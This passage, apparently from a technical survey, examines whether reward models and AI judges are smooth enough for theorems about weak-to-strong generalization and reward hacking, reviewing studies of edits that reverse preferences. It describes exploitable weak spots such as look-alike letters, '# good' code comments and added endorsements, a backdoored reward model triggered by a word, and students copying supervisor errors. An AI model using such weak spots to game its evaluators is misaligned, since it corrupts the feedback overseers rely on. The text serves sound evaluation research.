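The theory correctly indicated where the student would improve on its teacher. Among reviews that the rule didn't label, the student misclassified 16 percent of the negative ones and 29 percent of the positive ones, below the bounds of 37 and 33 percent.

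This is better evidence than most theorems in this area have, but it has gaps. Finding the set with the lowest expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers trained students on different samples and took the lowest value they found, which means the real c may be lower. The published results list expansion and error rates but not the students' measured robustness, which is the smoothness premise. A linear classifier on fixed embeddings is also much less able to copy a teacher's mistakes than a large language model is.

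### When the student treats neighbors differently

Lang and colleagues give an example of a student that learns nothing beyond its teacher. The student is a classifier that only counts words. Each "incredible" pushes it strongly toward a positive label, each "horrible" pushes it just as strongly toward a negative one, and it ignores all other words. It fits the training labels perfectly, repeats all of the teacher's errors, and has no basis for classifying a paraphrase that uses neither word.

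A more capable student can fail in the same way. If it can predict when a human supervisor will be wrong, it fits the labels best by reproducing the supervisor's mistakes, even when a close paraphrase of the input would get the correct label. Greater ability can therefore make the robustness premise less plausible. Lang and colleagues suggest choosing a student that fits the labels while staying as robust as possible on the neighborhoods, but they don't propose or test a training method for this.

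Robustness also doesn't help if the teacher's errors are systematic. If supervisors overrate confident wrong answers, most paraphrases of such an answer will be confident, wrong and overrated too. Few mislabeled answers then have correctly labeled neighbors, so c is small and a smooth student learns the error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) applies the expansion argument to the choice of training data. It relies on "overlap" examples, which contain both a simple pattern that the teacher recognizes and a harder one that only the student can learn. A robust student can extend the correct labels on these examples to neighbors that contain only the harder pattern.

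Even when all its premises hold, the theorem limits only the average error on inputs like those used in training. This doesn't rule out reward hacking if the student serves as a reward model.

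## Measuring how sharply reward models react to small changes

Several of the theorems above need a smooth proxy reward. Developers can test this assumption directly because they can query a reward model as often as they like. Published tests on image rewards look reassuring, but tests on text have found many harmless edits that reverse a reward model's preference.

### How to measure local sensitivity

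A useful test has five steps:

1. Choose a distance, such as the number of edited tokens or the gap between embeddings.
2. Generate small changes. These can be random noise, edits that follow fixed rules, paraphrases by a language model, or the results of a search for the most damaging edit.
3. Score the original and the altered response, and divide the change in score by the distance.
4. Compare the change in score with the normal gap between a good and a bad response.
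5. Report the typical ratio, the 99th percentile and the largest ratio found.

The fourth step is necessary because reward scores have no natural unit. Suppose a change in layout moves scores by up to 0.2 points, so the gap between two responses can shift by up to 0.4. That shift hardly matters if good responses usually score 4 points higher than bad ones, but it can reverse many comparisons if the usual difference is 0.3.

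Edits that preserve meaning are especially useful for finding errors in a reward model. They should leave the true reward unchanged, so a large change in the model's score is an error, and testers can identify it without knowing the true reward's Lipschitz constant. A large change may be correct for edits that alter the meaning, such as inserting "not".

The largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because an untested pair of inputs may have a higher one. Random tests easily miss rare jumps. A search for damaging edits usually finds higher ratios than random sampling does, but if it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. An upper bound has to be derived mathematically from the network itself.

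### What the architecture guarantees

Most text reward models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. For each token, attention computes a weighted average over the tokens in the text. The weights depend on the dot products between that token's internal representation and those of the others.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the simplest case, each of the N tokens is a single number. If the first token's number is zero, it gives every token the same weight, 1/N, and its output changes with its own number at the rate

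a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N

where a is a learned parameter and Var is the variance of the numbers. With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the slope is about 67, so moving the first token by 0.01 moves its output by about 0.67. With tokens at 0, 100 and −100, the slope is about 6,667. Since the numbers can be as far apart as we like, the slope has no upper limit.

The inputs of a working reward model are bounded, because its vocabulary is finite and normalization layers rescale its internal values. Kim and colleagues note that attention is Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs, but with a constant that depends on the size of the set. In the example, a range ten times as wide made the slope a hundred times as steep. The theorem therefore shows that the architecture doesn't provide a constant that holds for all inputs, not that any particular reward model is rough on real text.

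The constant also depends on the length of the text. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that on a bounded set it can grow as fast as √n, where n is the number of tokens. On real text, the local constant grew only about as fast as n^(1/4). Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens multiplies √n by 10 but n^(1/4) by only about 3.2. This is encouraging for a single attention layer, but the bound for a model with 32 such layers multiplies their constants, so a 3.2-fold increase in each could raise the product by a factor of up to 10^16. The actual increase is probably far smaller, but this bound can't be used to prove it.

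Kim and colleagues cite a proof that calculating the constant exactly is NP-hard even for simpler networks without attention, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. They also designed a version of attention that has a finite constant for all inputs, but developers would have to build their models with it. For existing reward models, most of the evidence comes from samples.

### Image rewards along a generator's path

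The most favorable measurements concern images. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, train generators that turn noise into an image in several steps. After each step, the generator can predict the finished image. Scoring every prediction takes a lot of computation, so the method scores three out of 50 and estimates the rest from how similar the images are. This assumes that similar images get similar scores.

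To check the assumption, the researchers used SD-Turbo, an open image generator, before any training on rewards. They compared every pair of predictions within each run, measuring the Euclidean distance between their latents, the compressed representations in which the generator works. They rescaled all rewards to between 0 and 1. The table gives the change in reward per unit of distance.

| Reward function | Median | 99th percentile | Largest |
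|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.00021 | 0.00098 | 0.00254 |
| ImageReward | 0.00011 | 0.00094 | 0.00246 |
| HPSv2 | 0.00016 | 0.00073 | 0.00248 |
| PickScore | 0.00019 | 0.00087 | 0.00181 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the distances. SD-Turbo's latent for a 512-by-512-pixel image has 16,384 numbers, so changing each by 0.1 gives a distance of 12.8. With L = 0.0025, the reward can change by at most 0.032. Changing each number by 1 gives a distance of 128 and a maximum change of 0.32. A constant this small would be quite informative if it held for all images.

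It matters which ratio a developer uses as the constant. Suppose an image has an Aesthetic Score of 0.8 and the developer wants to know which other images are sure to score at least 0.5. The largest ratio gives a radius of 118. The median gives a radius of 1,456, but at that distance the largest ratio allows the score to fall by 3.7, several times the score's whole range.

Even the largest ratio in the sample may be too low, because the pairs aren't independent. The 156,800 pairs correspond to 128 runs of 1,225 pairs each, and pairs from the same run show versions of the same picture. If we count each run as one observation, we can't rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that about 2 percent of runs contain a steeper pair than any in the sample.

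The sample also contains no pairs from different runs, no deliberately altered images, and no images from a generator that had been optimizing the reward, which is the kind reward hacking produces. Zhang and colleagues call Lipschitz continuity "a universal characteristic of reward functions" in this latent space, which goes well beyond their evidence. The sample suits their own purpose better, since they only need to estimate scores within a run, although the generator gradually changes during training.

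Another of their experiments suggests that scores are not perfectly steady even within a run. Scoring all 50 predictions gave worse training results than scoring three and estimating the rest. They think this is probably because the step-by-step scores are noisy and the estimates smooth out the noise.

### The value of a continuation

A second favorable test concerns text, but it measures a language model's own probabilities instead of a reward. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) describes a method that explores several continuations wherever the model is unsure about the next token. The theory assumes that if two next tokens lead to similar probabilities for the token after that, their best continuations also have similar log-probabilities. These log-probabilities may differ by at most Λ times the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that differs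 between the two next-token distributions.

One experiment took 100 prompts about math, code and science, added small random noise to each prompt's embeddings, and measured how much the next-token probabilities and the log-probability of a continuation changed. A straight line through the results had a slope of about 0.04. The 95th percentile of the individual ratios was about 1.5, nearly 40 times the slope.

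The choice between these two numbers has a large effect on the theory. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.8 and its rival 0.1, so the first leads by 2.08 in log-probability. If the two tokens result in completely different distributions, the distance is 1 and the theory subtracts Λ from this lead, leaving 2.04 for Λ = 0.04 and 0.58 for Λ = 1.5. The required computation grows with the inverse square of the remainder, so it is about 12 times as high in the second case. Once Λ reaches 2.08, no lead remains and the theory gives no bound. One ratio in twenty was above 1.5, and a worst-case theorem has to cover those too.

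The test also doesn't match the assumption closely. Slightly noisy embeddings usually don't correspond to any text, whereas the theorem compares continuations after two different tokens, such as "4" and "5" in a calculation. Evans and colleagues warn that the assumption may fail for rewards that jump. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether a reward model is smooth.

### Edits that reverse a reward model's preference

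RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench's examples in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some edits follow a template, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors, or use a language model to paraphrase the text. The rest target code, math or safety questions.

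The researchers tested ten leading reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven produce a score, and three are language models that read both responses and pick one. They compared rankings rather than raw scores, because an edit such as adding quotation marks may justify a slightly lower score but should affect both responses equally. The table gives the percent accuracy of four of the models before and after the edit, where guessing would give 50.

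| Edit | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats swapped (math) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" on correct code, "# good" on wrong code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

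The third row is striking because people can hardly see the difference. The fourth row's result may reflect a formatting pattern the models learned from their data. In the original math examples, the answer is in a box in every correct response and under a heading in every wrong one. When the researchers swapped the two formats, three of these four models became much less accurate.

The fifth row is harder to interpret because a human reviewer might also mark down correct code with "bad" written on every line, even though comments don't change what a program does. Paraphrases may also lose some of the original meaning, and Wu and colleagues checked them by hand only on a small scale.

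A drop in accuracy can also understate the instability, because newly correct preferences offset newly incorrect ones. Adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both responses raised the accuracy of one model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 70 to 91 percent. At least a fifth of its preferences therefore changed, even though the comment gave no information about which response was better. Scores can also change without changing the order of the responses. Wu and colleagues found large changes in raw scores even for some edits that hardly affected accuracy, and they warn that this could destabilize reinforcement learning.

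Their repair is an extra penalty during training. If s is the human rating of a response y, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y, the reward model r minimizes the average of

(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(ỹ))²

The second term penalizes any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. With α = 10, the accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

| Category | Original examples, without → with penalty | Edited examples, without → with penalty |
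|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 66.4 | 54.1 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9 | 75.3 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9 | 65.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty made all four categories more stable, including under edits that the model had not seen in training. But accuracy dropped less partly because it started lower, and on safety questions the penalized model was less accurate both before and after the edits. On difficult chat, paraphrasing lowered accuracy almost as much with the penalty (6.4 points) as without it (6.6 points), even though the model had trained on paraphrases.

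The penalized model was nevertheless better at choosing responses. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, an AI judge preferred the penalized model's choices in up to 59 percent of cases. It can therefore be worth giving up some accuracy on the original benchmark for greater stability.

### Searching for reversals

Wu and colleagues designed their edits without looking at how any particular model reacts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes two harsher tests, which used only pairs of responses that the reward model had ranked correctly at first. In the first, a language model repeatedly reworded both responses until the reward model's preference reversed or 15 rounds had passed. In the second, the researchers added a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases. The table gives percentages for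 a dataset of 2,312 human comparisons about harmlessness.

| Reward model | Correct at first | Of these, reversed by rewording | Of these, reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 4B | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 |
| Poisoned 7B | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 |

The first model's rankings were both initially correct and stable under rewording for only about 37 percent of all pairs. The results for added phrases are less clear evidence of error, because a false warning does make a response worse.

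The first three models had even higher rates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Added phrases reversed 99.4 percent of Beaver's correct preferences there. But Beaver had ranked only 14.4 percent of the pairs correctly, far fewer than guessing would. It may have ranked those pairs correctly by chance and by narrow margins, so a small change in score could reverse them. Reversal rates depend on the score gap between the responses as well as the reward model's slope, so they can't be used in place of a Lipschitz constant.

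The fourth model in the table came from an earlier study, in which researchers had corrupted a tenth of the training data so that a trigger word in the prompt would reverse the model's preferences. The word reversed them for 92.5 percent of the correct harmlessness pairs. Yet this model withstood rewording and added phrases better than the other three. A developer who tried only those two kinds of edit would have judged the corrupted model the most stable of the four. Deliberate search can also find meaningless text that a reward model scores above good answers.

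The proposed repair uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Reworded responses activated unusual features. On the harmlessness data, a classifier using these features distinguished reworded pairs from originals with 92 to 95 percent accuracy, compared with 51 to 56 percent using the raw activity.

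The researchers then tried to restore the correct order in two ways: suppressing the unusual features and learning a correction to the score. For the first Skywork model, the learned correction fixed 81.3 percent of the reversals caused by added phrases but only 20.5 percent of those caused by rewording. Suppressing features fixed 25.2 and 29.5 percent, respectively. When the added phrases differed from those in training, the correction's success rate fell to 68.7 percent. Nothing in the correction's training limits how steeply the corrected score can change, so it doesn't supply a Lipschitz constant either.

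### Sensitivity during training

In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measure a reward model's sensitivity during training. They trained models based on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on pairs of responses that people had compared. For each pair, they prepared versions of the preferred response with plainer formatting, less repetition, a more neutral tone or shorter text, and left the other response unchanged.

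The method records how much each edit changes the margin, which is the better response's score minus the other response's score. Only one response is edited, so the change in margin equals the change in that response's score, which is the numerator of the ratio in a Lipschitz condition. The method also counts a flip whenever the edited response scores below the other one.

Liu and colleagues report large shifts in the margin and "nontrivial preference flips" for several kinds of edit. These results are harder to interpret because they also count a flip when the model had already ranked the pair wrongly before the edit. In addition, an edited chat response has to share only 55 percent of its tokens with the original, so it may have lost useful content and deserve a lower score. The rules are stricter for math and code, where the overlap must be at least 85 and 75 percent respectively and all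 numbers must stay.

DynaCF gives sensitive pairs less weight in training, down to a tenth of the normal weight. RM-Bench, another test for reward models, has a hard section in which the worse response has the more attractive style. Accuracy on this section rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for the 4B model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for the 8B model. Guessing gives 50 percent, so the smaller model no longer favors the response with the more attractive style, but it picks the better response no more often than chance. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 69.0 to 73.1 percent for the 4B model and from 72.2 to 74.2 percent for the 8B model. DynaCF required 12 to 13 percent more computation.

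When the researchers measured sensitivity only once, before training, and kept the resulting weights, overall accuracy fell to 66.4 percent, below that of ordinary training. Measuring more often gave better results. A reward model's sensitive spots evidently change as it learns, so a developer who retrains a model has to repeat the test.

### From a reversal to a Lipschitz constant

These text studies mostly report reversals and accuracy, while theorems require a constant L. A reversal can be used to calculate a lower bound on L. Suppose a reward model scores response A 2 points above response B, but prefers B after both are reworded without changing their meaning. The gap has shifted by more than 2 points, so at least one score has moved by more than 1. If each rewording is 0.1 away from its original in an embedding space, the reward model's L in that space is more than 1/0.1 = 10.

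This drastically affects the covering argument from the beginning. If a developer wants to know every score to within 0.5 points in a 20-dimensional embedding space, raising L from 1 to 10 increases the number of scored responses needed from one to about 10^20.

A better embedding makes the problem worse. If it places the rewordings only 0.01 from the originals because they mean the same thing, L must be above 100, and the number of responses rises to 10^40. If it maps each rewording to the same point as its original, the reward model has no finite Lipschitz constant. A distance that follows meaning closely makes it plausible that the true reward is smooth, but it also increases the Lipschitz constant of an unstable reward model.

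The reversal is a problem for Proposition 3.3 of Ackermann and colleagues, which needs a β-smooth proxy with a small β, but not for every theorem about reward hacking. Their Proposition 3.4 needs only a smooth true reward, and under it steep changes in the proxy count as evidence of error. If a response and its rewording are equally good, people should choose each half the time. A proxy that scores them 1 point apart predicts that people will choose the higher-scored one 73 percent of the time, and the proposition's formula then gives an excess loss of at least 0.107 for each such pair.

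## Measuring how stable AI judges are

Developers often use an AI judge in place of a reward model. A reward model gives the same response practically the same score every time, but an AI judge gives its verdict in words, such as "yes", "B" or "4 out of 5", and may give a different verdict when asked again. A smoothness condition on an AI judge therefore has to apply to the probability of each verdict.

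### Verdicts and their probabilities

Suppose a judge accepts a response with probability 0.55 and a lightly edited version with probability 0.45. The probabilities differ by only 0.1, but at temperature zero, where a language model always picks its most likely next token, the judge accepts the first version and rejects the second. If the probability instead falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the verdict stays the same, although the change is four times as large. Counting verdict reversals is therefore a poor way to measure steepness, as it is with reward models.

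*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) calculates the probability of a verdict from the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible answer tokens. A tester can divide the change in this probability by the distance between the inputs, as with a reward score. If the judge reasons before it answers, the probability depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the tester has to sample the judge several times. Most studies record only verdicts and have to infer the change in probability by repeating questions.

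### Separating noise from sensitivity

AI judges can be quite noisy. For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two responses was better. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. This rate was zero for about three tasks in ten and above 20 percent for almost as many. The responses were deliberately close in quality, and their order varied at random, so part of the variation comes from the judges' preference for whichever response is shown first.

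Noise alone may change a judge's verdict when a tester rewords the instruction. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) therefore runs the judge on each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. It then subtracts the judge's agreement with itself under identical prompts from its agreement across wordings.

For example, suppose a judge says yes with probability 0.9 under wording A and 0.7 under wording B:

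- Two answers under A agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent.
- Two answers under B agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent, so the average for identical prompts is 70 percent.
- One answer under each wording agrees with probability 0.9 · 0.7 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 66 percent.

A tester who compared the wordings only once would see 34 percent disagreement, but 30 points of that would occur without any rewording. The remaining 4 points equal the square of the shift in probability, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The same relation holds for any yes-or-no question, so a small increase in disagreement can correspond to a much larger shift in probability.

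The result also depends on the temperature. At temperature zero, the judge in the example outputs yes under both wordings and loses no points. If its probabilities of yes were 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under the other, it would lose 4 points when sampling and 100 points at temperature zero. Results are therefore comparable only between judges that run with the same settings.

Noise can even make a judge look less sensitive to rewording. Bellibatlu's team ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and inside an agent harness, software that lets a model work as an agent. They couldn't set the temperature in the harness. When the judge rated how coherent summaries were, its agreement with itself under identical prompts was 99.8 percent when run directly and 68.4 percent in the harness. The measured effect of rewording fell from 20.6 to 12.4 points, even though the judge was less reliable. The team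 therefore draws no conclusions from results where agreement under identical prompts is below 90 percent.

### Rewording the instruction

The JudgeSense benchmark has 880 items with human labels. One pair of instructions is "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The study covered 25 judges from eight developers, all but one at temperature zero. The table shows how many percentage points agreement fell when the instructions were reworded, beyond the drop from the judge's own noise.

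| Judge | Coherence (1 to 5) | Factuality (yes or no) | Preference (A or B) | Relevance (A or B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.2 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.6 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.0 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.2 | 11.4 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Average of all usable results | 18.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.4 |

Most of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When the team merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Models from the same developer tend to behave alike. After allowing for this, only coherence and factuality showed losses clearly above 2 points. Nobody independently checked that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs are equivalent, so some of the loss may reflect real differences in meaning.

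Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five judge models five wordings of each instruction, across 12 datasets and at near-zero temperature. Their main measure is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With a fixed prompt, kappa was 0.89. Across the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their main table, though the paper gives 0.24 elsewhere. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

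The choice of measure explains part of the gap between the two studies. Suppose a judge says yes to 95 percent of responses under each of two wordings, and its verdicts match on 92 percent of them. Chance would produce 90.5 percent agreement, so kappa is only about 0.16. This seems to have happened with the yes-or-no questions in *Prompt Lottery*. The default wording gave the majority verdict in 94.7 percent of cases, yet average kappa on the four dialogue criteria was between 0.26 and 0.39. The instability was plainer on longer scales, where no score won a majority among the five wordings for 41 percent of items.

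Some combinations of judge and criterion were stable. Kimi K2.5 kept a kappa of 0.90 when judging whether answers followed from the evidence supplied, and GPT-oss-120B reached 0.85 on whether answers were correct. When the judges ranked four models, rewording changed 43 percent of the positions on one question-answering task and none on one dialogue task. A reversed ranking doesn't necessarily mean the judge is very sensitive, because models of nearly equal quality can swap places after a few changed verdicts.

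*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests smaller edits to the instruction: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms for five words. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions. Here it separates the quality of a response from the properties of each version of the instruction. For each version, the study measures how much the estimated quality varies among responses with the same rating, then compares this spread across versions. It treats a difference of up to 10 percent as acceptable.

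None of the seven judges met that standard on every criterion. Most values for text summaries were below 20 percent, while those for images ranged from 16 to 132 percent. But this measure can miss important changes. If a new wording raises every rating by one point, the same responses still share a rating, so the spread stays the same and the judge looks perfectly consistent.

Rewording a judge's prompt can shift its verdicts in one direction, and this bias doesn't average out over many responses. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares equivalent descriptions of the judge's role at temperature zero. Prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" produced more "harmful" verdicts in all four test conditions than prompts that called it an expert or a senior evaluator.

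### Editing the response

In most theorems about a smooth judge, the instruction is fixed and the response varies. A developer can keep the instruction fixed by always using the same prompt, so sensitivity to the instruction doesn't violate the smoothness assumption. It is still evidence of error, because if two equivalent instructions lead a judge to accept the same response with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, at least one of those probabilities is off by 0.1 or more, whatever the right value is.

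Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, edited the responses being judged. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges of student essays and of two sets of possibly harmful responses, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges.

| Change to the response | Essays (1 to 6) | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
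|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical repeats) | 38 | 68 | 83 |
| Layout, three kinds | 35 to 53 | 50 to 62 | 73 to 83 |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 72 | 58 |
| Longer version | 43 | 77 | 65 |
| Shorter version | 48 | not reported | 73 |
| Edit that should reverse the label | not tested | 63 | 50 |

These numbers mix stability with accuracy, because a judge that was wrong before the edit and stays wrong counts as a failure. On essays, the judges did better on paraphrases than on unedited text, so the edits can't be the main reason for the mismatches. On FORTRESS, paraphrases disturbed the judges more than layout changes did, which is the opposite of what Dev and colleagues conclude. With only about ten items per test, one item can move a judge's result by 10 points.

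The last row is a control, because a judge that hardly reacts to content will also pass most tests with harmless edits. The judges recognized only 50 to 63 percent of the edits that should have reversed the label, and guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50 percent.

Judges can be just as unresponsive to their instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test on health conversations in which the scoring criterion was reversed. The judge should have reversed its verdicts too, but it did so in only 17 percent of cases for one model's responses and 32 percent for another's. The safety judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reacted better. When a strict policy was made lenient, at least 99 percent of the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe. But the judges also changed verdicts when the policy was reworded with the same meaning.

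The best evidence that some judges are stable comes from the task of finding the step that caused a failure in an AI agent's log. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, paraphrased the agent's reasoning at the faulty step in 285 logs. Human reviewers rated 56 of 60 paraphrases as equivalent to the original and the other four as slightly different. Accuracy changed by 1.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.4 points for Claude Sonnet 5, both within the margin of error. Some of the judges' answers may have changed in ways that cancelled out, but a large net effect on accuracy is unlikely.

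Training a judge can destroy this stability. In the same logs, the benchmark's creators had inserted the errors in a way that accidentally cut off the agent's recorded reasoning right after the faulty step. Small models trained on the correct answers scored almost 100 percent. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the faulty step, these models lost between 31 and 99 points, while judges without this training lost at most 9.

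### Are newer or larger judges more stable?

Larger judges aren't reliably more stable. In JudgeSense, the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on factuality from rewording, and 3.2, 0.4 and 3.6 points on relevance. Choi and colleagues state that larger models are consistently more stable on text, but their results include clear exceptions. On HelpSteer-2, a set of rated chat responses, the inconsistency of coherence ratings was 21 percent for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 78 percent for one with 235 billion. They found no advantage for larger models on images.

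The evidence on whether newer models are more stable is mixed too. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most stable judge with usable results on all four JudgeSense tasks, and an older Gemini Flash was near the bottom. But Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, was the least stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues left out three flagship models because of their cost and tested no OpenAI models, so their results may not apply to the strongest judges.

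Subasic and colleagues argue that the problem persists in newer models because GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agreed poorly when scoring summaries. But both models could be perfectly stable and still disagree.

### Averaging over wordings and judges

Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces random noise. If a judge gives its usual verdict 86 percent of the time, a majority of three answers matches that verdict about 95 percent of the time. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, reaching 95 percent takes about 65 answers. In Yagubyan's data, 11 answers were enough on average to match the majority of 50. More answers only help identify the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

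A majority vote also makes the judge steeper. If an edit lowers the probability of a yes from 0.55 to 0.45, the probability that most of 101 answers are yes falls from about 0.84 to 0.16. A developer who needs a smooth judge should therefore use the average of the answers, whose expected value falls by only 0.1.

Averaging over wordings can also reduce sensitivity to changes in the response. If an edit reverses the verdict under one of five wordings, the average changes by 0.2 instead of 1, but if it reverses all five verdicts, the average still changes by 1.

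Subasic and colleagues compared such averages with human ratings on three datasets. The correlation was 0.42 to 0.49 for the default wording and 0.54 to 0.55 for the average of five wordings. It was 0.55 to 0.63 when they kept only scores that more than half of the wordings produced. But that rule gives no score for items without a majority score, which are probably the hardest. When they used the average for those items, the correlation was lower than with plain averaging on two of the three datasets.

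Shared errors limit panels of AI judges just as they limit panels of people. If 17 judges were each wrong on 30 percent of questions, independently of one another, their majority would be wrong on about 4 percent. Ba and colleagues tested a 17-judge panel on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and its majority was wrong on 23 percent of items. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading judges from seven model families provide only about as much information as two independent votes.

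Instability can still help find unreliable verdicts. Ba and colleagues combine the panel's uncertainty, mismatches between judges, and sensitivity to changes such as a different answer order into a risk score that needs no correct labels. In the half of the MMLU items with the lowest risk, the panel's error rate was 6 percent. On Chatbot Arena, the panel's verdict contradicted the human preference for 34 percent of all items and still did so for 20 percent of those in the lower-risk half.

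## Training or modifying models to be smoother

If a reward model doesn't meet a theorem's smoothness assumption, developers can try to make it smoother. They can limit the network's weights, average its output over random noise, or penalize steep changes during training. Only some of these methods give a proven Lipschitz constant. The others may reduce reward hacking, but they don't prove that the model is as smooth as the theorem assumes.

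### Capping a network's weights

A neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications. The Lipschitz constant of each one is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limits each matrix's largest singular value after every training step. One of its methods scales down the whole matrix. Another shrinks the singular values near or above the limit and leaves the small ones almost unchanged.

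A transformer needs further changes, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant for unbounded inputs. The team limited the size of the token embeddings, rescaled attention and removed the normalization layers. They also replaced the usual sum of each layer's input and output with a weighted average. The sum can double the constant even if the layer's own constant is 1, while the average keeps it at most 1 as long as no layer's constant exceeds 1.

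The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text.

| Limit on each matrix | Proved Lipschitz constant | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary model) | none | 39.4% |

The third model also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. Its proven constant is so large because it is the product of the layers' constants. The true constant may be far smaller, though a theorem can use only a proven one. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the network operates far from the worst case.

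Smaller networks lost less performance when made smoother. A transformer trained on Shakespeare with a Lipschitz constant below 2 had a lower loss than a published baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may be poorly tuned. A small image classifier with a proved constant of 15 matched the 45 percent accuracy of one with a constant of 7,619 and was more robust to deliberately altered images.

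Even a constant of 10 is too large for many purposes. If scores lie between −1 and 1, it doesn't limit how much the scores of two inputs more than 0.2 apart can differ, and in this design replacing a single token can move the input by up to 2.

A developer can lower any network's Lipschitz constant by scaling down its output, but this doesn't make a reward model more accurate. Under a KL penalty, dividing all scores by 100 has the same effect on the policy as multiplying the penalty strength τ by 100.

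Newhouse and colleagues list AI safety protocols as a possible use of such networks, citing doubly-efficient debate. But the constant K in that protocol describes how strongly a verdict depends on people's answers, and limiting a debater's weights doesn't change it.

### Averaging over noise

Another option is to leave the network alone and smooth its output. The developer adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the resulting scores. If the original scores lie between −1 and 1, the average has a Lipschitz constant of at most

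√(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.8/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves this for σ = 1, and *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) uses the general version for text classifiers. The bound holds because two nearby inputs produce almost the same distribution of noisy copies. It requires nothing of the original network, which may even have jumps.

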